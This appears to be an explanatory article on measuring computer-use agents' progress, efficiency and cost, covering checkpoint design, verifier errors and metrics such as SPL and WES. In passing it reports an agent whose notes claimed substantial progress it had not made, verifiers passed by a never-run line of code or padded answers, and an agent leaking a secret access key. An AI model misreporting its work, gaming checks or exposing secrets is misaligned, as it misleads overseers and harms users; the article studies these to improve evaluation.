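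Agents' success was less closely related to how long tasks take people. The paper calls a task hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 0.3 on it. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take under half an hour. Only 11.1% of these shorter tasks were easy for agents, meaning an average partial score above 0.7.

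One reason is that some actions that are trivial for a person are awkward for an agent working from screenshots. In a travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person just closes it, but an agent aims at the close button's position in the last screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Repeating the attempt adds steps without solving the problem.

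Completion rates fall more clearly as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Long runs therefore come disproportionately from tasks that agents fail, so this real benchmark has the same confounding as the invented example.

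The step count, then, is a useful description of workload. Developers can use it to estimate how long a run's history will get and how long to reserve a machine. It can also show that an agent can't have done the work. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guideline, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges, recovering employee details from an earlier report and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email can also change the task partway through. An agent that clicks through this task one action at a time and stops after ten steps has certainly left something out. A low step count is weaker evidence of unfinished work for agents that write code, because one script may replace dozens of clicks.

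### Compare steps on the same tasks, with the outcomes

To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator has to run them on the same tasks in the same harness, count their steps the same way, and report the outcomes next to the counts. The harness alone can change both the step count and the score. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna through a direct connection to the model and through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. At low effort, Codex cut the average from 10.1 steps to 7.2 and raised the score from 61.8% to 75.6%. At medium effort, it cut the average from 14.4 steps to 9.5 but lowered the score from 75.6% to 67.6%. If two models run in different harnesses, the result applies to each pairing of model and harness, not to the models themselves.

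Suppose two agents, P and Q, meet these conditions on 100 invented tasks. The evaluator groups the tasks by which agents completed them and averages the steps in each group.

| Who completed the task | Tasks | Steps by P | Steps by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 22 | 35 |
| Only P | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| Only Q | 5 | 50 | 70 |
| Neither | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| All tasks | 100 | 48.3 | 32.5 |

On the 40 tasks that both agents completed, P took 37% fewer steps than Q. Q's average in the bottom row is a third lower than P's because Q stopped after 20 or 30 steps on the tasks it failed. The 40 shared successes are likely to be the easier tasks, so P's advantage may not carry over to harder ones.

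The 40 tasks that neither agent completed are the hardest to judge. P took 70 steps on each of them and Q took 30. P may have done most of the work and missed one detail, or it may have clicked a disabled button 60 times. Both agents score zero for completion either way, so the evaluator has to check which parts of each task they finished.

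## Write checkpoints that measure real progress

Checkpoints can show how far two agents got on a task that both failed, but only if each checkpoint represents something the user asked for and the verifier can detect it. The evaluator has to write and test the checkpoints before running any agent.

### The procedure

1. **Derive the requirements from the instruction.** Go through it phrase by phrase and write down each result the user asked for. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, applied a strict rule to the hardest tasks that a model generated. Every item had to trace back to something explicit in the prompt, with the same quantities and no hidden extras.

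2. **Make each requirement verifiable.** "The agent handled the email well" gives a script nothing to look for, but "the Sent folder contains a message to Dana with the PDF attached" does. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, rank the evidence. The state of the software comes first, then screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer, with the agent's own notes last. In one run they reviewed, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, while its notes recorded substantial progress.

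3. **Set the weights.** Do this before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick weights that favor an agent.

4. **Run the verifier on the untouched starting state.** The score should be zero. If the Reports folder already holds an old march.pdf, an agent that does nothing earns a fifth of the credit on the expenses task. Deleting the old file solves this. If the starting score $P_0$ can't be brought to zero, $(P - P_0)/(1 - P_0)$ gives the share of the remaining work that the agent did. With a starting score of 0.2, a final score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

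5. **Test the verifier on alternative correct solutions and on near misses.** The March total may be a formula or a typed number, and the PDF may come from a menu or a command. The verifier should accept all of these and reject February's total. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, had a coding agent draft the verifiers for their 110 tasks, and every draft contained mistakes or missed steps. They debugged each one on a correct document that a person had made, then on documents made by a real agent, which exposed further bugs.

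6. **Have people solve the task from the instruction alone.** For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people completed each task independently. The team then ran several strong agents to find solutions that the task's writer hadn't expected.

A recorded solution is also useful when every agent fails a task and the evaluator needs to know whether the task is broken. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes replaying the reference solutions for nine test environments that no agent had solved, and the verifiers accepted all nine. But a solvable task can still have a faulty check. In a random sample of 20 environments, six had a wrong expected answer or required an output format that the instruction left unclear.

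Gill and colleagues estimate that this work takes 9 to 18 hours of expert time per task. Even then, a case that nobody tested may still come up. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes deliberate attempts to make an evaluator fail, recommends treating an evaluator as tested within stated bounds rather than certified correct.

### Three scoring designs

OSWorld 2.0 scores what the agent leaves behind, while Odysseys scores the record of the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels every step.

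| | OSWorld 2.0 | Odysseys | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 200 | 305 |
| Checkpoints per task (average) | 27.25 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Evidence | final state | all actions and screenshots | all actions, screenshots and written reasoning |
| Judge | mostly scripts | a model, once per checkpoint | a model, once per run |
| Order of checkpoints | any | any | fixed |
| Credit for a result later undone | no | possible | possible |

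OSWorld 2.0 can rely on scripts because the evaluators host their own copies of email, banking and chat services, so a script can read the records directly. Model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. They assess things such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements, using yes-or-no checklists instead of giving a grade. The team accepted a judge's prompt only after testing it on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar.

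This is the most reproducible of the three designs, but it doesn't record when the agent met each checkpoint, so it can't distinguish an agent that finished a file and then ruined it from one that never created one.

Odysseys runs on live websites, whose internal records an evaluator can't read. A model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, therefore receives one checkpoint at a time, together with the full list of actions and every screenshot, and answers success or failure. To test this judge, Jang and colleagues had people mark the checkpoints on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

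$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The judge and the people agreed on 92.3% of individual checkpoints. Because most checkpoints passed, chance would have produced about 64% agreement, so kappa is 0.788. Kappa was 0.849 for whether a run had met all its checkpoints, but only 0.508 for a judge that gave one verdict on the whole run without separate checkpoints.

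The comparison somewhat favors the checkpoints, because the people marked the same list that the checkpoint judge used, whereas the whole-run judge came from another benchmark and used a different method. All the runs came from one agent. Still, the choice of judge affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 25.0% to 21.5% under the whole-run judge's single verdict, but GPT-5.4 was ahead under checkpoint judging on both partial score (55.4% to 49.8%) and completion rate (33.5% to 31.0%).

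OSWorld-Pro has 2,814 checkpoints, called subgoals, ordered so that each depends on the ones before it. Annotators reviewed each step of a set of recorded runs and noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

The agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals, attempted about 11.5% without completing them, and never attempted 23.1%. So they never reached or never tried two-thirds of the subgoals they missed. When an agent gets stuck on the third subgoal of nine, its partial score shows how far it got, but not whether it could have done the other six. A low score on a chain of dependent checkpoints may come from a single weakness near the beginning.

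The step labels also expose waste that a final check would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 steps that were irrelevant to the goal.

Human labeling is too expensive to repeat for every new agent, so Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for their main results. It agreed with the human label in 94.1% of cases on whether the agent eventually completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It was much less reliable on whether a particular step had made progress, scoring 74.7 on a 100-point accuracy measure, compared with the reviewer's 94.1. A model judge's count of completed checkpoints is therefore more trustworthy than its count of steps that made progress.

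For most evaluations, final-state scripts are the best choice when the evaluator controls the software, and a judge with one question per checkpoint is the best substitute on live websites. Step labels are worth collecting for a sample of runs to find where agents get stuck.

### Progress after each step

Gan and colleagues turned checkpoints into a curve in their October 2026 audit of WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. Suppose a task has $m$ checkpoints, and let $z_k(t)$ be 1 if checkpoint $k$ holds after step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Progress after step $t$, and the change that the step produced, are

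$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k(t), \qquad \Delta(t) = P(t) - P(t-1)$$

The completion step $\tau$ is the first step after which every checkpoint holds, so $P(\tau) = 1$. A checkpoint with missing or ambiguous evidence scores 0. The audit weights all checkpoints equally, as in the formula, unless the task specifies its own weights.

Here is an invented six-step run of the expenses task. The agent batches its actions, so one step can meet two checkpoints.

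| Step | What the agent does | Checkpoints met | $P(t)$ | $\Delta(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters the total and saves the sheet | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | exports march.pdf, which shows the total | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | deletes the total while tidying the sheet, and saves | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | restores the total and saves | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | emails the PDF to Dana with the right subject | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
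| 6 | opens the Sent folder to look at the message | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The completion step is 5. All six changes add up to 1.0, the final progress minus the starting progress of zero. The positive changes alone add up to 1.2, because the agent gained the first checkpoint twice. An evaluator who counts only gains would reward an agent for breaking things and repairing them.

If the run had ended after step 3, the final state would be worth 0.4, although the agent had reached 0.6 one step earlier. Gan and colleagues keep both figures, and use "attained progress" for the highest value of $P$ so far. Attained progress helps with diagnosis because it shows that the agent could do the work and then lost it. But the user is left with a sheet that has no total, so the final state should determine the score.

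Judges that read the whole trajectory can give credit for progress that the agent later undoes. The people who checked the Odysseys judge marked whether the agent met each checkpoint during the run, so an agent that puts the right shoes in the cart and later removes them could keep the credit. If the result has to last, the checkpoint should require it at the end, as in "the cart contains the shoes when the run ends".

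The curve also shows progress that a pass-or-fail score does not capture. Gan and colleagues analyzed 40 failed runs that had used up their 25-step budget. The runs' peak progress averaged 56.2%, and eight runs reached at least 80%.

### Credit without progress

A long list of checkpoints can make a score look precise even when many of them are trivial. Suppose the evaluator adds five more to the expenses task: open the spreadsheet, open the export window, open the Reports folder, start the mail program and open a blank message. An agent that does only these things scores 50% without producing anything. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask, for each checkpoint, whether the user would be better off if the agent stopped right after meeting it.

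Overlapping checkpoints count one achievement or one mistake twice. In the expenses task, an agent that adds up the wrong column fails both the sheet checkpoint and the PDF checkpoint for a single error. It would fail only one if the PDF checkpoint tested whether the PDF matches the saved sheet. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to remove duplicates and significant overlaps while making sure the list still covered the whole goal. Checkpoints don't need to be merged just because one depends on another. The agent has to export the PDF before attaching it, but attaching it is separate work.

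Shortcuts are harder to foresee, because the check passes and only the user notices the problem. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A verifier that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. *Veritas* (2026) reports worse cases from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One verifier searched an analysis script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never ran could satisfy all five. Another checked which of the relevant genes an agent had listed but ignored wrong additions, so listing extra genes carried no penalty.

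An agent that takes an unusual route isn't necessarily cheating. If it creates march.pdf with a command instead of the export menu, the user still has the file they wanted. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sensibly propose that the verifier should test exactly what the task states. If the instruction requires a particular method, the verifier has to check the method. Otherwise it should accept any route to the result.

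That rule leaves out harm that nobody would think to mention in the instructions. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key with it. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the score. An evaluator who wants to include them in the score should deduct points for the damage, because awarding points for its absence would give credit to an agent that never started.

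### How often verdicts are wrong

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues measured scoring errors by rechecking 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models labeled every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the verifier rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. Another five were unclear. With a sample this size, the true share is plausibly between 10% and 22%.

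| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The errors have different causes. WebArena's text matching rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents encountered a broken search engine and tests meant to block bots. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they show that a recorded failure can come from the grader, the task or the website.

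These errors can change a score by several points. If 14% of the failures that scripts record are actually successes, as in the OSWorld sample, an agent with a reported completion rate of 60% has completed almost 66% of the tasks, assuming that all its passes are correct. Dong and colleagues can't test that assumption because they checked only failures.

Evidence of undeserved passes comes mainly from inspecting verifiers. *Veritas* reports that 27 of 82 verifiers from Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one when the team ran them. Of the flaws that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. These counts of flaws in the code don't measure how often real agents pass undeservedly, but they suggest that correcting only undeserved failures would push scores too high.

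*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a different kind of check, in which one agent explores the evidence to verify another agent's work. The verifying agent's verdicts differed from the benchmarks' on 81 of 814 recorded runs. In a separate test on OSWorld, it passed 28 runs that the official verifier had failed, and the official verifier was wrong on about 18 of them.

Scoring errors can make longer runs look worse than they are. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the same memory aid under two step budgets. The automatic verifier passed 49 tasks with a 15-step limit and 43 with a 25-step limit, so the longer budget seemed to hurt performance. After people reviewed the failures, the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm came from verifier errors.

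An evaluator can't recheck everything, but reviewing a random sample of passes and failures gives a rough error rate in each direction. The report should show the original scores beside the corrected ones. Reviewers also need the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues withheld them, one of their models found 8 cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

### When checkpoints stand for unequal work

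When checkpoints have equal weights, a partial score of 0.8 means that the agent met 80% of them, not necessarily that it did 80% of the work. Suppose a task has five checkpoints. One is to match 40 receipts with bank charges, which takes a person 36 minutes. The other four are to set the file name, folder, recipient and subject line, which take a minute each. Agent X does only the four small jobs and scores 0.8 for 4 minutes' worth of a person's work, while Agent Y does only the matching and scores 0.2 for 36 minutes' worth.

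| Weighting | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weights by human time | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Matching split into eight checkpoints, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Weighting checkpoints by human time fits the idea of progress best, since it estimates how much of the user's work the agent has done. But someone has to time each part, and time isn't the same as importance. Sending the claim takes seconds, but sending it to the wrong person may matter more than mismatching a receipt. Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty for the agent, which may match all 40 receipts with one script.

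Splitting the large job into smaller checkpoints is often easier than giving it more weight, and it also gives credit to an agent that matches half the receipts. But the evaluator then has to decide how finely to split the job, which affects how much it counts toward the score. Even with equal weights, whoever writes the list of checkpoints makes that judgment.

A weighted sum doesn't suit requirements that make the whole result unusable when missed. Gill and colleagues found that agents' failures on visual requirements, such as slide layout, made documents unusable even when the agents had passed more than half of the other checks. The evaluator can mark such a requirement as an essential checkpoint and cap the score of any run that misses it. The completion rate gives similar protection against overrating these runs, without a cap.

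Even so, the two measures can rank real agents differently. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Claude Opus 4.8 (93.1% versus 86.7%), but Opus completed every feasible subgoal on more tasks (77.7% versus 74.8%).

An evaluator can answer the objection by scoring the same runs under two or three defensible sets of weights. This takes almost no extra work because the checkpoint results stay the same. If one agent leads under every set, the choice of weights doesn't affect which agent comes out ahead. If the lead changes, as it does between X and Y, the evaluator has to report which parts of the work each agent did, because a single partial score can't show which one made more progress.

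## Divide cost by progress

Once every run has a partial score and a record of what it consumed, an evaluator can divide one by the other. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same agents differently.

For a single run, let $s$ be the partial score, $c$ the number of checkpoints met, $n$ the number of steps and $K$ the cost in the evaluator's chosen unit.

- Progress per step is $s/n$. Higher is better.
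- Cost per checkpoint is $K/c$. Lower is better.
- Cost per completed task needs a whole set of runs. It is the total cost of all of them, failures included, divided by the number of tasks completed.
- Path efficiency is $\ell/n$, where $\ell$ is the number of steps in a reference trajectory, meaning a known good solution. It normally counts as zero if the agent didn't finish.

The four invented runs of the expenses task show how these differ. Suppose a person can do the task in 10 steps.

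| Run | Steps | Checkpoints met | Progress per step | Steps per checkpoint | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 of 5 | 9.1% | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| B | 6 | 1 of 5 | 3.3% | 6 | 0 |
| C | 58 | 5 of 5 | 1.7% | 11.6 | 0.17 |
| D | 100 | 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 100 | 0 |

A ranks first on every measure. B, which totalled the column and stopped, made almost twice as much progress per step as C, which finished the task. Path efficiency ranks C above B because it counts unfinished work as zero. The four runs together took 175 steps and completed the task twice, which is 87.5 steps per completed task.

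### Early versions of the ratio

Such ratios appeared in 2024, when most benchmarks still reported only success rates. *CRAB* (2024), a set of 120 tasks on a Linux desktop and an Android phone, divides the share of checkpoints an agent completes by the number of actions it takes, and separately by the number of tokens it uses.

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reported the inverse of progress per action, steps per checkpoint, on live websites. GPT-4 took the fewest steps per checkpoint (2.47) and Mixtral-8x22B the most (4.80). Yet Mixtral completed more tasks than Claude 3 Opus (17.3% against 14.4%), which took only 3.52 steps per checkpoint.

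WebCanvas also provides a human baseline for GPT-4's 2.47 steps per checkpoint. The people who recorded solutions for its 542 tasks took 4,550 steps to pass 2,439 checkpoints, or 1.87 steps per checkpoint, so GPT-4 took about a third more. The comparison is rough because the models ran on only 104 of those tasks and GPT-4 met fewer than half of the checkpoints, probably the easier ones.

### Odysseys and the missing reference length

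In April 2026, Jang and colleagues made progress per step one of the main results of Odysseys, under the name trajectory efficiency. They calculate the ratio for each task and average over all $N$ tasks:

$$\text{trajectory efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

The table gives their results with a limit of 100 steps. The last column, added here, is each model's mean partial score divided by its mean number of steps.

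| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Steps per task | Trajectory efficiency | Mean score ÷ mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 81.3 | 1.06% | 0.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 64.4 | 1.15% | 0.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 80.4 | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 41.7 | 1.12% | 0.92% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6% | 13.5% | 78.3 | 0.75% | 0.54% |
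| Qwen-3.5-4B | 42.9% | 10.7% | 86.4 | 0.69% | 0.50% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 28.5% | 6.5% | 86.1 | 0.42% | 0.33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 76.6 | 0.23% | 0.13% |

Jang and colleagues treat the best value, 1.15%, as evidence that agents are inefficient. This value is on a different scale from scores of 50% or 70%, because even a perfect run scores only 2% if it takes 50 steps and 1% if it uses the whole budget. An agent that completed every task in exactly 87 steps would also score 1.15%. That agent is very wasteful if the tasks can be done in 20 steps, but close to ideal if they need 80.

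Completion rates stay near zero for about the first 15 steps, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the minimum number of interactions that the simplest tasks require. If so, the ratio could reach at most about 6.7% on those tasks. The maximum must be far lower on a task such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't normalize the ratio because they don't know the optimal number of steps for any task. Readers can therefore use the 1.15% figure to compare agents on these 200 tasks, but not to conclude that any of the agents is inefficient.

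Run time is also evidence of inefficiency. Opus 4.6 takes roughly 30 minutes for a 100-step run, and Jang and colleagues are surely right that few people would want to wait that long for these tasks.

Progress per step also barely reflects how much an agent gets done in total. Doubling the limit to 200 steps raised Opus 4.6's completion rate from 44.5% to 76.5%, but its trajectory efficiency only moved from 1.06% to 1.08%. Similarly, a run that meets half its checkpoints in 100 steps scores 0.5%, and it still scores 0.5% if it meets the other half in the next 100. The steady ratio is useful for showing that the later steps were about as productive as the earlier ones, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes fewer than half of the tasks from one that finishes three-quarters.

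GPT-5.4's lead over Opus also depends on what counts as a step, because GPT-5.4 averages 2.03 actions per model call and Opus always takes one. Dividing progress by actions instead of model calls gives GPT-5.4 about 0.42% per action and Opus 0.85%.

### Two ways of averaging

The last two columns of the Odysseys table use the same data but rank different models first. GPT-5.4 has the highest mean of the per-task ratios, at 1.15%, followed by GPT-5.4-mini and Opus. Dividing the mean score by the mean number of steps puts GPT-5.4-mini first, at 0.92%, although it completes 10.5% of the tasks and Opus completes 44.5%.

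The two calculations give tasks different weights. The mean of ratios counts every task equally. Dividing the totals counts every step equally, so a 90-step run has nine times the influence of a 10-step run:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i}{n_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

An invented example with one easy task and one hard task shows how the order can change.

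| | Easy task | Hard task | Mean of ratios | Total score ÷ total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | score 1.0 in 10 steps | score 0.5 in 90 steps | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Agent G | score 1.0 in 20 steps | score 1.0 in 60 steps | 3.3% | 2.5% |

G finishes both tasks in fewer steps overall. But F has the higher mean of ratios, because its quick success on the easy task contributes 10% and a long task can contribute at most a percent or two.

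All eight models in Odysseys have a higher mean of ratios than ratio of means, which means their short runs achieved more per step than their long ones. The gap is widest for GPT-5.4, at 0.29 points, which moves it from second place by ratio of means to first by mean of ratios. The mini model does well on both measures largely because its runs are short, since stopping early raises progress per step when the remaining checkpoints take more steps to reach.

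Both averages are valid. The mean of ratios gives the average rate of progress on a task picked at random. The ratio of totals gives the progress a fixed number of steps would produce across the whole workload, which is closer to what someone paying for the steps wants to know. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on map and location data, reports both kinds of average for its efficiency measure. Reporting both is a good habit because the second number requires no extra runs, and a difference between the two shows that an agent's efficiency depends heavily on task length. At a minimum, the report has to name the average it used.

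### Comparing a run with a known good route

Researchers who build robots and simulated agents that move through buildings faced the same problem earlier, and they had an advantage, since software can compute the shortest route through a building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

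$S_i$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal in run $i$ and 0 if it didn't, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The minimum keeps any run from scoring above 1. An agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds in half of its runs and always takes the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary. If it succeeds in half of its runs and takes paths twice as long as necessary, its SPL is 0.25.

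The agent also has to declare that it has arrived, because Anderson and colleagues didn't want to reward it for stumbling across the goal without recognizing it. They thought an SPL of 0.5 would be a good result in a complex unfamiliar building, and recommended measuring people's SPL to find out what is realistic on a given set of tasks.

For computer use, $\ell$ and $p$ become steps, and the weaknesses of SPL carry over. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, list several that specialists knew but others might not:

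- SPL gives no partial credit. An agent that crosses a building and stops just short of the goal scores the same as one that never moves, as would an agent that forgets only the attachment in the expenses task.
- Success and failure add a lot of noise. Suppose an agent's path efficiency is always 0.8 when it succeeds and it succeeds on half of 100 tasks by chance. Its SPL averages 0.40 with a standard error of 0.04, so two identical agents could easily finish five points apart.
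- Long tasks are more forgiving. One wasted step lowers the score to 0.80 on a 4-step task and to 0.99 on a 100-step task, so SPL values from benchmarks with very different task lengths aren't comparable.
- Some waste is free. Turning on the spot doesn't lengthen a path, and in computer use a request for another screenshot may not count as a step.

The shortest route may not be the fastest either. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes this point about robots, which lose time on tight turns around obstacles. Computer-use agents lose time on thinking. In one example from *OSWorld-Human*, two agents completed the task of creating a restricted user account in 50 and 54 steps. The first took over 40 minutes and the second took almost twice as long, mainly because it drafted several candidate actions at each step and had a model judge them.

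Several benchmarks separate path length from success by comparing only successful runs with the reference. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of agents on live websites, divides the agent's steps by a human reference length and averages over the tasks the agent completed. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the reference, while the other agents took about the same number. Those other agents still weren't as good as people, because they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck in dead ends, and the average excludes their failed runs. Operator explored more, which takes more steps but can save a task that would otherwise fail. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) uses the same success-only ratio for phone agents. It also reports cost per step, which doesn't account for progress and would improve if an agent added cheap, useless steps.

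Subtraction can be more informative than division when there are several kinds of effort. *RideWay* (2026), which tests agents that call tools and converse, separately counts the tool calls and turns an agent uses beyond the fewest a person needed. Some successful agents use many extra calls and hardly any extra turns, while others do the reverse. A single ratio would hide that difference, which matters if only the turns take up a customer's time.

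Without a reference route, an evaluator can measure a run against the step budget. The Efficiency–Quality Area in *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) gives a successful run $1 - a/B$, where $a$ is the number of rounds the agent used and $B$ is the budget, and gives a failed run zero. With a budget of 100, run A in the expenses example scores 0.89 and run C scores 0.42. C would score zero with a budget of 50 and 0.71 with a budget of 200, so scores are comparable only between agents that had the same budget. An evaluator can also use the shortest successful run by any agent as the reference. This works for every task that at least one agent has solved, but older scores have to be recalculated whenever an agent completes the task in fewer steps.

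### The human routes in OSWorld-Human

*OSWorld-Human* supplies reference routes for all 369 tasks in the first OSWorld. Two graduate students in computer science wrote down a route for each task, following the forum answer or tutorial it was based on, if there was one. They checked each other's work, then performed the routes on the virtual machine to confirm that OSWorld's verifier accepted the results. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, except in tasks about the operating system itself. Each reference is therefore the route of a competent ordinary user, and an agent that writes code may take a shorter one.

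Each task has two reference lengths. The single-action length counts every click and typed string as a step. The grouped length combines actions into one step if a person could perform them all correctly from the same view of the screen, such as ticking "black & white" and then clicking Print. Grouping shortens spreadsheet tasks from 13.6 steps to 5.9 on average, since the whole sheet stays in view. It shortens email tasks only from 9.6 to 8.8.

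The paper combines these lengths with success in a weighted efficiency score (WES). In the later version, published in 2026, it has two parts:

$$\text{WES}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{t_{\text{human},i}}{t_{\text{agent},i}}, \qquad \text{WES} = \text{WES}^+\left(1-\frac{\bar t_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

$r_i$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, $\bar t_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs, and $S$ is the step budget. WES⁺ is SPL without the cap at 1. The factor in parentheses penalizes an agent for taking many steps on tasks it fails. For the four runs of the expenses task, WES⁺ is (0.91 + 0.17)/4 = 0.27. The two failed runs averaged 53 steps out of a budget of 100, so WES is 0.27 × 0.47, or about 0.13, compared with a success rate of 0.50.

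Penalizing long failures makes some sense. According to the team's conference slides, agents were looping in 66% of the steps in failed runs of 50 steps or more.

The paper's headline result is that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary, up from 1.4 to 2.7 times in the first version. The higher range comes from dividing the success rate of Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5 by its WES. The agent completed 41.4% of the tasks, and its WES is 15.6% with single-action references and 9.6% with grouped ones, which gives 2.7 and 4.3. The range is therefore not purely a count of steps, and the increase doesn't mean the agents got worse.

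The first version reported the success part separately, as 28.2% and 17.4% for Agent S2. Dividing 41.4 by those scores gives 1.5 and 2.4, so on the tasks it completed, the agent took roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the human route, or 2.4 times as many if the person may group actions. The penalty for failures accounts for the rest of the increase to 2.7 and 4.3. The later scores are 0.55 times the earlier ones in both cases, which is what the new penalty would produce if failed runs used about 45% of their budget.

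The penalty favors agents with large step budgets because *OSWorld-Human* sets $S$ to each agent's own budget, which it calls the fairest policy. According to the table in the paper's first version, Agent S2's failed runs used about 44% of a 50-step budget, or 22 steps, while those of UI-TARS-1.5 used about 38% of a 100-step budget, or 38 steps. UI-TARS-1.5 wasted far more steps on its failures but would still receive the milder penalty, 0.62 instead of 0.56. Evaluators who use WES should use the same $S$ for every agent.

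Path length changes the ranking even without the penalty. InfantAgent completed slightly more tasks than Agent S2 running on Claude 3.7 (35.3% against 34.5%), but its WES⁺ with single-action references was lower (13.3% against 20.0%).

### Cost per checkpoint and per completed task

The agents' ranking changes more drastically when cost is measured in dollars. *OSWorld 2.0* reports each model's average cost, steps and partial score per task, and its tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average. GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5% corresponds to about 0.495 × 27.25 = 13.5 checkpoints. It averages $25.50 and 95.2 steps per task, or about $1.89 and 7.1 steps per checkpoint. These figures are approximate because the benchmark gives its checkpoints different weights and some tasks have many more checkpoints than others.

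The table shows the same calculation for three other agents. Both Claude models ran with batched tool calls, and MiniMax M3 made one call per step.

| Agent | Cost per task | Steps per checkpoint | Cost per checkpoint | Cost per completed task | The same with $20 of review per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 6.9 | $4.85 | $351 | $449 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 7.1 | $1.89 | $196 | $350 |
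| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 12.1 | $2.52 | $185 | $295 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 53.8 | $0.39 | $52 | $487 |

Opus 4.8 needs the fewest steps per checkpoint, and MiniMax needs almost eight times as many. The order is reversed in dollars per checkpoint, because an Opus 4.8 step costs about 70 cents and a MiniMax step costs less than a cent. The difference comes partly from the price per token and partly from the amount of reasoning, as Opus 4.8 writes about 2,200 tokens per step and MiniMax about 220.

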